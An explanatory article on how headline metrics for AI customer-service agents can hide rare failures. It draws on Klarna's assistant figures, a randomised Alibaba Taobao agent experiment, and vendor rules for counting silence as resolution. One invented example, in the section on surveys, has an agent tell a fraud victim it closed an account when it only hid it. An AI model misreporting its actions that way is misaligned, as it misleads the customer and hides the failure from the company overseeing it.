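# When average metrics hide rare failures in deployed AI agents

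## Headline metrics and claims of parity

An AI agent is software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, such as settling a refund or driving a car. Companies that use agents usually judge them by headline metrics, which are single figures calculated over all cases, such as the mean time to solve a customer's problem. If the agent's figure matches the figure for human staff, the company can claim parity. That claim may be correct, but a customer with an unusual problem learns very little from it. A type of case that makes up 1% of the work has 1% of the weight in the average, so an agent can fail at it most of the time while the headline metric barely changes.

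Methods for finding such failures are older than AI agents. Survey statisticians and medical researchers have long split a population into groups and scored each group separately before combining the scores. The practical difficulty with agents is that rare cases provide little data. Evaluators must also judge how much a failure that affects one customer in a hundred should count against a service that works for the other ninety-nine. Most of the public examples come from customer service, though the evidence on rare cases is better for self-driving cars and medical imaging.

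### Klarna's announcement of February 2024

On 27 February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna (2024) announced the first month's results of a customer service assistant that ran on OpenAI's models. The assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna equated this with the work of 700 full-time staff and expected the assistant to add $40 million to profit that year. It reported that customer satisfaction was "on par with human agents" and that customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes, down from 11. Repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, which it attributed to more accurate resolution. OpenAI's customer story *Klarna* lists the same figures with no further detail.

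The 2 and 11 minutes are resolution times, measured from the start of a contact until the company counts the matter as closed. Companies differ on whether timing starts when the customer joins the queue or when somebody answers, and Klarna did not say which it used. In May 2025 a spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive (2025) that "response times" had improved by 82%, which matches the fall from 11 minutes to 2. But response time usually means the wait for a first reply, and software that answers at once will cut that wait whether or not it solves the customer's problem.

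Klarna's workload figure makes the 11 minutes even harder to interpret. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, but 700 people working 160 hours a month supply only 112,000. Staff may have handled nearly four chats at once, or the 11 minutes may have included time in a queue. The assistant may also have received shorter chats, which a person would have closed in about three minutes. If so, 11 minutes is the wrong baseline for those chats, and much of the apparent gain in speed comes from comparing easy chats with average ones. The announcement doesn't include the calculations needed to tell which explanation is right.

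Satisfaction is usually reported as a customer satisfaction score (CSAT), the average rating from customers who answer a survey after a contact. It therefore excludes customers who do not reply. Klarna says in its *Annual Report 2025* that it surveys customers after phone and chat contacts with its first-line support, asking whether it resolved the reason for the contact and how satisfied they were. For the 2024 comparison, Klarna did not publish the two ratings it compared or the number of replies.

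A repeat contact is a customer coming back about the same issue within a set time. This figure comes closest, of those Klarna chose, to measuring whether the problem went away, although customers who give up don't come back either. Klarna reported a 25% fall without giving the time window or the starting level, so the fall could have been from 20% to 15% or from 4% to 3%. The technology news site The Decoder reported it as a 25% decline in the error rate, which is a different quantity because customers don't always come back after a wrong answer and sometimes come back after a correct one.

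Klarna's announcement omitted two common metrics. One is the resolution rate, the share of cases that the company counts as solved by its own definition. Klarna claimed more accurate resolution but gave no rate. The other is the escalation rate, the share of cases that the agent hands over to a person. Klarna said customers could still choose a person but did not disclose how many did. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tried the assistant and found that it recited documentation and quickly passed him on to human support; he called it "basically" a filter. If many difficult chats ended that way, it matters whether they count among the 2.3 million, and whether their minutes went into the assistant's average or the staff's. A low escalation rate would not have been reassuring by itself. Wilson (2026) points out in *Klarna's AI Customer Service Roadmap* that it can conceal customers who gave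 up or found no way to reach anyone.

### The missing breakdown

Klarna also gave no breakdown by case type, which was the larger omission. A case type is a group of cases that share a feature relevant to success, and the case mix is each case type's share of the work that an agent or a person receives. Klarna said its assistant handled queries including refunds, returns, payment problems, cancellations, disputes and invoice errors. Checking whether a payment went through means looking up a record, but settling a dispute over goods that never arrived means deciding between two parties' different accounts of what happened.

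Klarna published one satisfaction comparison, one pair of resolution times and one change in repeat inquiries for its AI assistant, combining all types of inquiry across 23 markets and more than 35 languages. Nobody outside the company can tell from those figures whether the assistant handled disputes as well as human agents, did better on payment questions and worse on disputes, or received fewer disputes than the human agents did.

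Julie Geller, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thought the mix of requests explained much of the result. She told CX Dive that the assistant was taking "high-volume, low-complexity requests", and that satisfaction generally holds steady when a company automates such work. If she is right, the finding of parity would be valuable to a company that receives millions of easy requests, but it would not extend to harder ones.

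Parity also depends on which workers the agent is compared with. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later argued that customer service had historically relied on outsourced staff with "limited product knowledge" who followed rigid templates, according to CX Today's *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. Matching such staff is easier than matching experienced specialists. The savings also depend on the baseline. Fintech Takes, a financial technology newsletter, reported that Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The first drop came before the assistant launched.

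### The change of course

In its first-quarter results, published in May 2025, Klarna reported that customer service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years while satisfaction held steady. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with what Siemiatkowski had told Bloomberg earlier that month, that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the outcome was "lower quality". Ivanova (2025) reported those remarks in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, along with his promise that customers would always be able to reach a person.

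Headlines about Klarna's return to human staff exaggerated the size of the change. The new scheme, in which people would log in and take customer service work when it suited them, had started with two workers. A spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "still AI-first" and that, apart from those freelancers, it was still not replacing employees who left. Klarna had also never stopped using people for customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* noted that Siemiatkowski hoped the scheme would eventually replace "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna was still paying through outside firms.

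That September he conceded in a Reuters interview that Klarna "probably over indexed a little bit" (*Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots*, 2025). He was talking about cost-cutting across the whole company at the expense of service and product improvement, so the remark is weak evidence about the assistant in particular.

By November the company was again reporting success. It said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time staff, had saved $60 million, and was again "on-par" with people on satisfaction. In the same CX Dive (2025) article, Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, said that customers had complained of generic answers and of an assistant that could not handle more complicated, nuanced questions. This is the most direct public evidence of trouble with harder cases, but she gave no counts and did not compare these complaints with earlier ones about human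 staff. Her account and Klarna's figures can both be true, because average satisfaction can hold steady while a small share of questions are handled badly. A steady average is equally compatible with a few loud complaints and no general problem.

As of 2026 Klarna runs a mixed service. In the annual report, which its board signed in February, the company describes an assistant that works around the clock in more than 25 markets, with the option of asking for a person or a callback if it cannot resolve the issue. First-line teams can deal with uncomplicated complaints, while specialist teams take the complex or serious ones. Looking back on 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which CX Dive covered, Siemiatkowski described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as the "VIP experience". He gave "Hey, did I pay Klarna?" as an example of the simple questions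 that had made the switch to AI possible. Satisfaction with the people Klarna now recruits directly was "through the roof", he added, without a number. (The assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage in Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026) is a newer personal assistant, and the 2024 figures do not describe it.)

None of this proves a tail failure, meaning a high failure rate or a severe failure in a case type too rare to move the headline metric much. "Lower quality" could mean that the assistant handled complicated questions badly, which would fit both Leggett's remarks and the later division of labour. It could also mean a mild decline across all questions that the surveys were not sensitive enough to detect. Part of the change may also have been commercial. Siemiatkowski justified the promise of a human option "from a brand perspective", and a company about to list its shares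 had reasons to adjust its message in either direction.

The question would be much easier to settle with resolution and repeat-contact rates for a case type such as disputes, from before and after February 2024 and reported separately for the assistant and for people. Klarna probably has much of this data. It classifies each complaint by cause and compiles monthly reports for senior management, and it told investors on its earnings call for the third quarter of 2025 that it inspects about 5,000 interactions a week in detail (Klarna, 2025). Neither the 2024 announcement nor the annual report's account of customer support includes a score by case type.

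### Three meanings of "the tail"

People who worry about averages often say that an agent fails "in the tail", which can mean at least three different things. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 chats a month.

The tail can be a rare type of case. Perhaps 500 of the chats come from customers who report that a stranger opened an account in their name. These cases form a tail because they are rare, and the agent might handle them well or badly. To measure how well it handles them, the company has to label the cases and score them as a group.

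In performance engineering, the word more often refers to extreme values of an outcome, such as the slowest 1% of chats. Those 1,000 chats may have nothing else in common. Most could be ordinary refunds that stalled because a shop was slow to confirm a return. A company can find them without labels by sorting chats by duration, and can report the 99th percentile, the time that 99% of chats stay under. But sorting by duration will not find the identity theft cases if the agent gets them wrong quickly. If the agent tells a fraud victim to pay the bill and closes the chat after 90 seconds, that chat ranks among the fastest and improves the mean duration.

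Risk analysts use "tail" for rare but severe harm. For example, one customer a month might lose a home loan because the agent reported a debt that did not exist. This harm can arise in the most common type of case, a routine question about a balance, so scoring rare case types separately may miss it. Finding it requires a record of consequences, many of which appear long after the chat has ended and outside the company's systems.

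The three meanings overlap, which is why the word causes confusion. Identity theft cases, for example, are rare, may take a long time to resolve, and can be ruinous if mishandled. But the remedies differ, and reporting the 99th percentile of resolution time doesn't show how a company's agent treats victims of fraud.

### Why companies still want averages

Companies have good reasons to keep their headline metrics, the first being that they take little extra work to produce. Mean resolution time requires only the time stamps that the chat software already stores, and CSAT requires a survey that most service departments already send. Breaking either metric down by case type requires someone to define the types, label every chat and keep the labels consistent as products change.

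Averages are also more stable than rates for rare case types. If a company handles 20,000 chats a month and 15% of customers come back about the same issue, chance alone will move that rate by about half a percentage point either way. A case type that makes up 0.5% of the work has only 100 chats, so its rate can swing by about 7 points with no change in the agent. With several dozen case types on a dashboard, at least one would look alarming most months by chance. This argument for averages weakens as volume grows. At 2.3 million chats a month, a 0.5% case type has 11,500 chats and its rate is steady to within about two-thirds of a point, so a company of Klarna's size could publish repeat-contact rates for fairly rare case types with little distortion from chance. Satisfaction by case type would be noisier because only some customers answer surveys.

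The best argument for the mean is that, unlike a median or a percentile, it gives the total when multiplied by the number of cases. If Klarna's figures are right and the two sets of chats were comparable, saving nine minutes on each of 2.3 million conversations saved customers about 345,000 hours in a single month. The total is the relevant quantity for deciding how many staff to hire or whether the service as a whole is improving, and a company that ignored it to focus on the case type it handles worst could easily make most of its customers worse off. The mean tracks the total because it gives every case the same weight, so a case type counts in proportion to how often it comes up, however much is at stake for the customers in it.

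## How an average absorbs a failing case type

A short formula gives the weight of each case type in an average. Suppose an agent's work divides into k case types. Let w₁, w₂ and so on stand for their shares, which add up to 1, and m₁, m₂ and so on for their mean scores. The overall mean is then

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₖmₖ

The score can be minutes, stars or a yes-or-no outcome, since a rate is the mean of ones and zeros. If one case type's mean score changes by d and each type's share of cases stays the same, the overall mean changes by only w × d, where w is the changed type's share.

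The identity theft cases make up 0.5% of chats. If the agent's resolution rate for them drops from 90% to 10%, the overall rate falls by 0.005 × 80, or 0.4 percentage points. Chance alone can move the overall rate by half a point in a service with 20,000 chats a month, so a manager who watches only the total would have no reason to look further.

A failure can also vanish when its share is fairly large, provided that other types improve at the same time. If a type with share w falls by d, the remaining cases need an average gain of only w × d / (1 − w) to leave the total where it was. For a type that makes up a fifth of the work and falls by 10 points, that is 2.5 points. (All this assumes a constant case mix. When the mix changes too, the total can even move in the opposite direction from every one of its parts, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.)

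### The Taobao experiment

In August 2024 the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba ran an experiment in which the average hid a failure, because the failing cases were a small share of the total and a gain elsewhere offset the loss. The experiment took place on Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace, where about 38,000 remote gig workers answered customers by chat. That May the company had developed an agent built on a large language model. The agent identified the customer's problem from the order record and chat history, asked follow-up questions, and then applied the scripted procedure for that problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*.

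Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to work with the agent and 345 to continue without it. In both groups, Alibaba labelled each incoming chat as eligible for the agent, if the issue was standardised, or as needing a person. In the treated group, the agent handled the eligible chats while workers supervised and could take over, and the workers handled the rest themselves. Workers in the control group handled all their chats. The data cover 680,676 chats. The researchers estimated the agent's effect by comparing how each group's results changed between the first two weeks of August, before the launch, and the 17 days after it.

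Averaged over all chats, the deployment looked harmless. Chats became 3.2% shorter. Ratings rose by 0.055 on a one-to-five scale, and the rate of repeat contacts within seven days, which averaged 43%, rose by 0.3 percentage points. Neither increase was distinguishable from chance. Alibaba could fairly have announced faster service with no loss of satisfaction, much as Klarna had done six months earlier.

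The eligible chats, 5.8% of the total, went differently. Their ratings fell by 0.412 points relative to the control group, while ratings in the other 94.2%, which people handled, rose by 0.091. The formula combines the two:

0.058 × (−0.412) + 0.942 × 0.091 = −0.024 + 0.086 ≈ 0.06

This is close to the reported 0.055 but doesn't match it exactly, partly because individual chats don't all carry equal weight. The researchers averaged each worker's chats by day before running separate regressions for all chats, eligible chats and the rest. Also, only about 17% of chats received a rating, and the eligible chats' share of those may not be exactly 5.8%. The difference is small compared with the total's standard error of 0.033.

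The ratings on Taobao have a mean of 3.57 and a standard deviation of 1.77, which is close to the largest possible for that mean, so most of them must have been ones and fives. With ratings like these, a fall of 0.412 is roughly what happens when one customer in ten gives one star instead of five.

The small share would have hidden this failure even without help from the other chats. On its own, the fall would have lowered the total by 0.024 points, and with a standard error of 0.033 the total has to move by about 0.065 before the change counts as statistically significant. Ratings in the eligible chats could therefore have dropped by as much as 1.1 points without a significant change in the total. For a case type with a 2% share, the limit disappears altogether. Every customer with that type of problem could have gone from the average rating to one star, and the total would still have shown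 no significant change. (The lack of a significant change does not establish that two services are equally good, which takes a different kind of test.)

A rise of 0.025 in the other chats would have offset the loss, and the actual rise was more than three times as large. Wang and colleagues attribute this gain to the agent as well. With part of their load gone, treated workers switched away less often from the chats they were handling themselves, and spent about 6 seconds less away from each one. Workers spend an average of 213 seconds per chat attending to something else, so this change is small and may not explain the whole gain. But because Alibaba assigned the workers at random, it is reasonable to credit the deployment with the improvement, whatever the mechanism.

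The total is useful for judging whether customers as a whole were worse off under the new arrangement. They probably weren't, since the 95% confidence interval for the overall change in ratings runs from a fall of 0.01 to a rise of 0.12. But the total is very weak evidence of whether the agent serves customers as well as people do, because people handled 94% of the chats behind the figure.

The difference matters most when a company considers giving the agent more work. Alibaba extended the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended. If the two effects on ratings stayed the same while the eligible share grew, the overall change would reach zero at a share of about 18% and turn negative after that. The effects would probably change, since relieving workers of more chats might further improve the chats they still handle, and newly eligible issues might suit the agent better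 or worse. Still, a steady overall rating at an eligible share of 5.8% is weak evidence of what would happen at 30%.

### Rare and easy

A case type can be rare without being difficult. On Taobao, Alibaba gave the agent standardised issues, for which the company had already written step-by-step procedures, and sent the complicated ones to people. Nearly three-quarters of the chats that the agent completed without human help were about payments, a category that made up only about 7% of chats on the platform. The chats that the agent completed alone were rare in the experiment because Alibaba had so far let it take only a small part of the work.

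Julie Geller argued about Klarna that satisfaction generally holds steady when a company automates simple requests. On Taobao, satisfaction with those requests fell. The experiment shows the risk of checking an agent only on cases that look hard, though it doesn't refute a generalisation about many companies. An evaluator who assumed that standardised chats were safe and sampled only the complicated ones would have found that ratings had risen.

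### Where the agent lost ratings

Two programs monitored each of the agent's chats, one for signs of frustration and the other for requests beyond what the agent could do. Either program could escalate the chat to the supervising worker, who could also step in without an alert. Wang and colleagues also sorted 11,069 chats by what had happened and compared each group with similar chats that control workers had handled from start to finish. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 1% level.

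| What happened | Chats | Rating | Repeat contacts | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation (request beyond the agent's abilities) | 4,879 (44.1%) | −0.007 | +0.4 points | +21%* |
| Emotional escalation (signs of frustration or doubt) | 954 (8.6%) | −0.928* | +6.0 points* | +50%* |
| Worker stepped in before any alert | 1,362 (12.3%) | −0.524* | −3.2 points | +10%* |
| No escalation | 3,874 (35.0%) | −0.858* | −0.6 points | −48%* |

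The durations differ from those in the paper, which treats coefficients on a logarithmic scale as percentage changes. This approximation is accurate enough for small changes, but a coefficient of −0.646 means that chats became 48% shorter, not 64.6% as the paper reports.

Eligible chats became about 15% shorter on average, but nearly two-thirds of the agent's chats took longer than they would have with a person from the start. All of the time saved came from chats that the agent finished alone.

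The emotional escalations have the worst scores in the table and have received the most attention. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, a co-author of the experiment, says the key finding is that human rescue may not work once a customer has become strongly negative. But these chats were about 0.5% of all chats on the platform, so a fall of nearly a full point in their ratings lowers the overall average by less than 0.005.

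About two-thirds of the fall in the agent's ratings came from chats with no escalation and no intervention by the worker. Multiplying each group's share by its change in rating gives −0.30 for these chats, −0.08 for the emotional escalations, −0.06 for those where the worker stepped in first, and almost nothing for the technical escalations. The sum is −0.45, reasonably close to the −0.412 from the main analysis. The chats with no escalation were also the fastest, and a company that measured success by the absence of escalation would have counted them all as successes.

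### How far to trust the split

The comparison between eligible and other chats is more reliable than the comparison by escalation type. Alibaba assigned the eligibility label in the same way for treated and control workers, so the −0.412 is based on comparable chats. Nobody can know the escalation type until the agent has acted, and a control worker's chat has no escalation type.

To deal with this, the researchers looked for a control chat to match each of the agent's chats, on the same kind of issue and with a similar customer and a worker with a similar record. They also had a language model score the customer's first message for anger and urgency, and matched on those scores. This rules out the simplest objection, that customers in the emotional group arrived angrier, but some of them may still have been bound to become angry during the chat, whoever handled it. A customer who learns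 that a refund is impossible may lose patience with a person too. The matched control chats include many customers who never heard bad news, so the agent would look worse in this group even if it had done no worse than people. For this reason, the −0.928 and the 6-point rise in repeat contacts are probably too pessimistic.

The same bias should favour the agent in the chats with no escalation, because this group leaves out most of the customers who showed frustration or asked for something the agent could not do, while the matched control chats still include such customers. Ratings in the group still fell by 0.858, which makes this the more convincing of the two large declines. The group also includes some customers who silently gave up on the agent, but their low ratings would be a fair part of its score. The result for technical escalations is also fairly robust, because those chats should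 be harder than average and their ratings still matched those of the control workers.

Wang and colleagues point to late handovers and reduced effort to explain why workers didn't rescue more of the emotional chats. These handovers tended to come late in the conversation, after the customer's mood had already soured. Workers then sent about 9 messages, compared with 10 in the other escalated chats. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, according to a language model's scores of the transcripts. Wang and colleagues interpret this as learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail.

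Workers did make less effort in emotional chats, but the difference was modest, and some of the evidence for it has a simpler explanation. They contributed 43% of the exchanges in those chats, against at least 60% in the others, but anyone who joins a chat late will have a smaller share. The new pay arrangement could also have discouraged effort on all escalated chats, because workers could earn a quality bonus on the chats that needed a person, while the eligible chats paid by volume alone. However, pay doesn't explain why workers tried less with angry customers than with technical problems.

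### When ratings and repeat contacts disagree

Customers whose chats the agent finished alone gave much lower ratings than customers served by people, but they came back no more often. The estimate for repeat contacts is precise enough to exclude a rise of much more than one percentage point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent probably resolved these problems as well as people did, and that customers disliked its style of communication. If so, the failure is milder than the word suggests, because customers had a worse experience but got their problems fixed just as well.

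Among all chats eligible for the agent, the rate of repeat contacts rose by 2.3 percentage points in the main analysis, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers grouped the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and was significant at the 5% level. They treat the hourly analysis as a robustness check and describe the effect on repeat contacts as limited. A safer reading is that the experiment does not rule out a small increase in unsolved problems among these chats.

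The agent in this experiment is more than two years old, and a current one might well hand over far fewer chats for technical reasons, so the size of the rating drop is a poor guide to agents in 2026. Lu told Tuck that she believed the systems were improving but were still far from automating customer service completely. If customers objected mainly to the agent's manner, better problem-solving alone would not remove the drop.

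An earlier experiment at Alibaba, with several of the same researchers, also found a change in ratings without a clear change in repeat contacts. The company had built an AI assistant in 2023 that diagnosed the customer's issue and drafted messages, which workers could use, edit or ignore. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that access to the assistant made service faster and raised average ratings, but had no significant effect on whether customers returned about the same issue within three days. In the agent experiment, ratings fell instead. Customers seem to base their ratings on how the conversation feels, while whether they return seems to depend more on whether the problem is solved.

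The average gain also hid a loss among the best workers. The researchers ranked workers by the ratings they had received before the experiment. With the assistant, the lowest performers improved the most, while the top fifth received lower ratings and had more customers return. These top workers also spent more time away from the chat and took longer to reply in its later stages, which the researchers interpret as a disruption of routines that had worked well. Because they made up a fifth of the workforce, the average would have shown their decline if other workers had not improved.

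### Cancellations and repeat complaints

In a third experiment, the benefits of AI varied with the reason for the contact. At a company that sells weekly meal subscriptions, AI suggested replies to staff, who handled the conversations themselves. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, the study covered 138 employees and more than 250,000 conversations over a year, and employees with the suggestions replied 22% faster. The company gave employees the tool on different dates. Zhang and Narayandas (2026), in *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, checked that neither an employee's experience nor their earlier workload predicted the date.

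The main outcome was customer sentiment at the end of the chat, scored from the customer's last message and adjusted for the mood of the first. The suggestions raised it by 0.45 on average, on a scale with a maximum of 2. Among conversations with a known purpose, the gain was about 0.41 when the customer wanted to cancel and 0.26 when the customer was repeating a complaint.

The researchers' examples explain how such a gap could arise. When one customer asked to cancel, the AI told the employee that the reason was dietary and suggested a plan with low-fat meals, which gave the employee something new to offer. When another customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries, the AI traced the errors to a newly opened fulfilment centre. The employee could explain the problem and offer credit, but nobody in the chat could fix the warehouse, and the customer replied that this was "not a solution". Reply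 times also fell more for repeat complaints than for any other category, so a company that judged the tool by speed would have concluded that it worked best on them.

The institute's summary says that sentiment "barely improved" for repeat complaints, which makes the gap sound more certain than it is. The gain of 0.26 is well over half the gain for cancellations. The estimate is also very imprecise, and the difference between repeat complaints and the broad "other" category used as the baseline is not statistically significant. The true gain could be close to zero or as large as the gain for cancellations. The warehouse example makes a smaller benefit plausible, but the data do not establish it.

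The study found that the tool's main benefit, its speed, was a disadvantage with one group of customers. They had first dealt with an automated chatbot that failed to understand them. When a person took over and replied very quickly, they suspected they were still talking to a machine, and their mood improved more when the replies came more slowly. The data run from December 2020 to November 2021, ending a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the supplier did not update its model during that time. It is hard to say whether customers' far greater experience with fluent software since then has made them more tolerant of fast replies or more suspicious of them.

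## How surveys and resolution counts miss failed cases

Wang and colleagues could find the badly rated Taobao chats by separating one case type from the rest, because those chats were in the data. That method can't find failures that are missing from the data or recorded as successes. Suppose a customer discovers that a stranger has opened an account in her name. The company's agent tells her that it has closed the account, when it has only hidden it in her app. She might suspect something is wrong and leave without saying so. She might insist on talking to a person, who fixes the problem. Or she might believe the agent, give it five stars, and hear from a debt collector three months later. In each case, a company that relies on surveys, resolution counts and average times could overlook the agent's failure.

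### Who answers the survey

Most customers never rate their chats. On Taobao 17% did, which is a high share. At a consumer-goods company studied by Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, it was 6%, and *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) reports a response rate of about 0.6% for a survey shown inside an online product. A low response rate does little harm if the customers who answer resemble those who don't. If they differ, the survey average is wrong by

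survey average − true average = (1 − r) × (average of those who answer − average of those who don't)

where r is the share who answer. Statisticians call this non-response bias. Chasing a few more replies barely reduces it, because raising r from 6% to 12% only shrinks the first factor from 0.94 to 0.88.

The bias can be large when the outcome affects who answers. If the service solves a share p of cases, and customers answer with probability a when it solves their problem and b when it doesn't, the share of satisfied replies is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). In an invented example, staff solve 80% of cases and the agent solves 60%. Customers whom staff fail to help are as likely to answer as the rest, perhaps because the employee asks for feedback before the conversation ends. Most customers whom the agent fails to help close the window before the survey appears.

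| | Staff | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Problems solved | 800 | 600 |
| Replies from customers with solved problems | 160 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| Replies from customers with unsolved problems | 40 (20%) | 20 (5%) |
| Solved, according to the survey | 80% | 86% |

The agent appears 6 points better even though it is 20 points worse. Sometimes dissatisfied customers are the most likely to reply, and the survey then makes a service look worse than it is. If 10% of satisfied customers and 20% of dissatisfied ones replied, a service that solved 80% of its cases would score 67%. A company cannot tell from the survey alone which of these situations it is in.

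A company can check whether survey response rates differ between the agent's chats and those with staff. Wang and colleagues found similar rates in their treated and control groups throughout the experiment. This is reassuring about the experiment as a whole, but the agent was involved in so few of the treated group's chats that a change in who rated its chats would hardly show in the group's overall rate.

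Analysts often correct a survey by giving extra weight to groups that answered too rarely. A company could do this by case type, so that identity theft counts for its true share of the work. The correction assumes that, within each type, people who answer are like people who don't. If victims of identity theft answer only when the agent has helped them, the extra weight makes the successes count for more and still misses the failures. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025) explains that when whether people respond depends on how satisfied they are, reweighting by group can fail or even add bias. It proposes modelling how answers arrive over time instead, which can reveal the bias.

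### Silence counted as success

The resolution rate avoids the problem of missing survey replies because the company classifies every case itself, but the company then has to decide how to count customers who stop responding. A customer who hangs up during a phone call leaves a clear record, but *The Co-Production of Service* (2020) notes that customers in text-based service can abandon the queue silently. A customer who stops typing after an answer may have what she needs or may have given up.

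Intercom, which sells customer service software, counts a customer's silence as success. It charges $0.99 for each case that its agent, Fin, resolves. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* calls a resolution "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "Ok thanks" and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. Fin's documentation sets the waiting time for an assumed resolution at 24 hours. According to Sher's guide, Intercom counts the case as resolved and charges for it even if the customer leaves out of frustration.

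A company can set Fin to collect information before it passes a customer to staff. According to the guide, if a customer asks for a person but stops replying before supplying the information, the conversation still counts as resolved, even though the customer has made clear that the answer was not enough.

Other rules keep some failed cases from counting as resolutions. Fin hands over customers when it detects frustration, and Intercom doesn't charge for those escalations. A customer's silence after a clarifying question doesn't count, because Fin hasn't answered anything yet. If the customer comes back to the same conversation, even in a later billing period, Intercom cancels the charge. Companies can also look up every conversation they paid for and check a sample of the assumed resolutions. There is also a reasonable case for the basic rule, because many satisfied customers never say thank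 you, and counting only confirmed resolutions would understate what the agent achieves.

Under the pricing that Zendesk, a competitor, introduced in August 2024, a chat counts as an "automated resolution" after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI evaluation has also found the reply relevant, though a relevant reply can still be wrong. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a stricter check, in which a language model reads the conversation to verify that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. In its marketing, Zendesk argues that "a conversation that simply ends" is not a resolution and that many vendors charge for it anyway. Yet the 2024 rules allow something similar for support tickets. If the software sends certain automatic replies and nobody responds for 72 hours, Zendesk counts a resolution, and the rules for those replies mention no evaluation.

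Fin and Zendesk's agent could therefore have different reported resolution rates for identical conversations. Both vendors also earn money based on the count, so they have a reason to prefer generous definitions, although a customer that notices it is paying for failures can switch vendors.

A survey by Ada, another vendor of customer service agents, suggests roughly how much counting silence as success could inflate resolution rates. Moore's *What 2,000 consumers told us about AI customer service* reports that AI alone had fully resolved the most recent interaction for 24% of consumers, while 11% had abandoned theirs without asking for a person or trying again. If all of those 11% had left after receiving some answer, a rule that treats silence as success would report a resolution rate of 35%, and nearly a third of the interactions it counted as resolved would be ones the customer had abandoned.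 The true figure is probably lower, since some customers leave before they get an answer. Ada also has an interest in showing that the typical agent performs poorly.

Customers' politeness can also make a failed case look resolved. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (Potteiger, 2026) describes a customer who wrote a few civil messages about a refund that would not go through, thanked the support agent, and then gave the lowest rating, commenting "too convoluted". A rule that treats thanks as confirmation that the problem was solved would count this case among the clearest successes.

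### Means, medians and percentiles

A customer who gives up quickly also lowers the average resolution time if the company counts the chat as resolved. Suppose that 90 out of 100 chats take 2 minutes, 8 take 10 minutes and 2 take 2 hours. The mean is 5 minutes. If another ten customers give up after a minute each, the mean drops to 4.6 minutes, even though the service has failed ten more people.

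Other summaries of the same 100 chats describe different customers. The median is 2 minutes, meaning half of the chats last no longer than that. It describes the typical customer well, but would not change if the two longest chats took a week. The 95th percentile is 10 minutes, meaning 95% of chats last no longer than that. The 99th percentile is 2 hours, and it is the only one of the three that reveals the longest chats. The mean also responds to them, but it combines their effect with that of every other chat. If the 90 short chats became a minute faster while the two longest grew by 45 minutes each, the mean would stay at 5 minutes.

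High percentiles need plenty of data. With 500 chats a month, about 25 lie beyond the 95th percentile but only about five lie beyond the 99th, so the 99th fluctuates a lot from month to month. Companies also can't combine percentiles as they combine means. The average of two teams' 95th percentiles is generally not the 95th percentile of all their chats, so companies have to calculate it from the individual times.

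These figures are unreliable if the wrong times are recorded for customers who gave up. *To Wait or Not to Wait* (2018), a study of call centres, explains how statisticians handle callers who hang up. A caller who hangs up after 20 minutes would have had to wait longer than that for an answer, but nobody knows how much longer. Statisticians call such a time censored, and methods developed for survival data can estimate percentiles from a mixture of complete and censored times. In their basic form, these methods assume that people who leave would have faced the same waits as those who stay. Customers with hard problems are probably more likely to leave, so the estimates may still be too favourable.

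A simpler approach is to count every abandoned case as never resolved. In the example with ten extra customers, the median then stays at 2 minutes, but the 95th percentile has no value because 9% of customers never got a resolution. Reporting that half of customers had an answer within 2 minutes and 9% never got one is much more informative than reporting a mean of 4.6 minutes.

### Telephone waits at the US Social Security Administration

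The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, is an unusually well-documented example of how much the choice of average can matter. Its main published measure of waits on its national phone line is the average speed of answer. After Senator Elizabeth Warren disputed the agency's figures, the SSA Office of the Inspector General recalculated them from the call records in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025). The agency offers a callback when the expected wait exceeds five minutes, and a caller who accepts the first offer is counted in the average as having waited zero minutes.

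The table covers the 2025 fiscal year (October 2024 to September 2025). Most of the figures are from the audit, but the yearly averages in the first two rows are from Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025).

| Measure | October 2024 | September 2025 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed of answer, with immediate callbacks as zero | 13 min | 7 min | 16 min |
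| Average wait on hold for callers who did not choose a callback | 51 min | 19 min | 59 min |
| Average wait for a callback | 109 min | 62 min | 109 min |
| Average time on the line before giving up | 26 min | 22 min | 22 to 38 min, by month |

Staff answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and completed 23.8 million callbacks. Averaging a 59-minute wait for people who held with a zero-minute wait for callbacks gives about 17 minutes, close to the published 16. Counting the time until the callback raises the average time to reach an employee to about 95 minutes, roughly six times the published figure.

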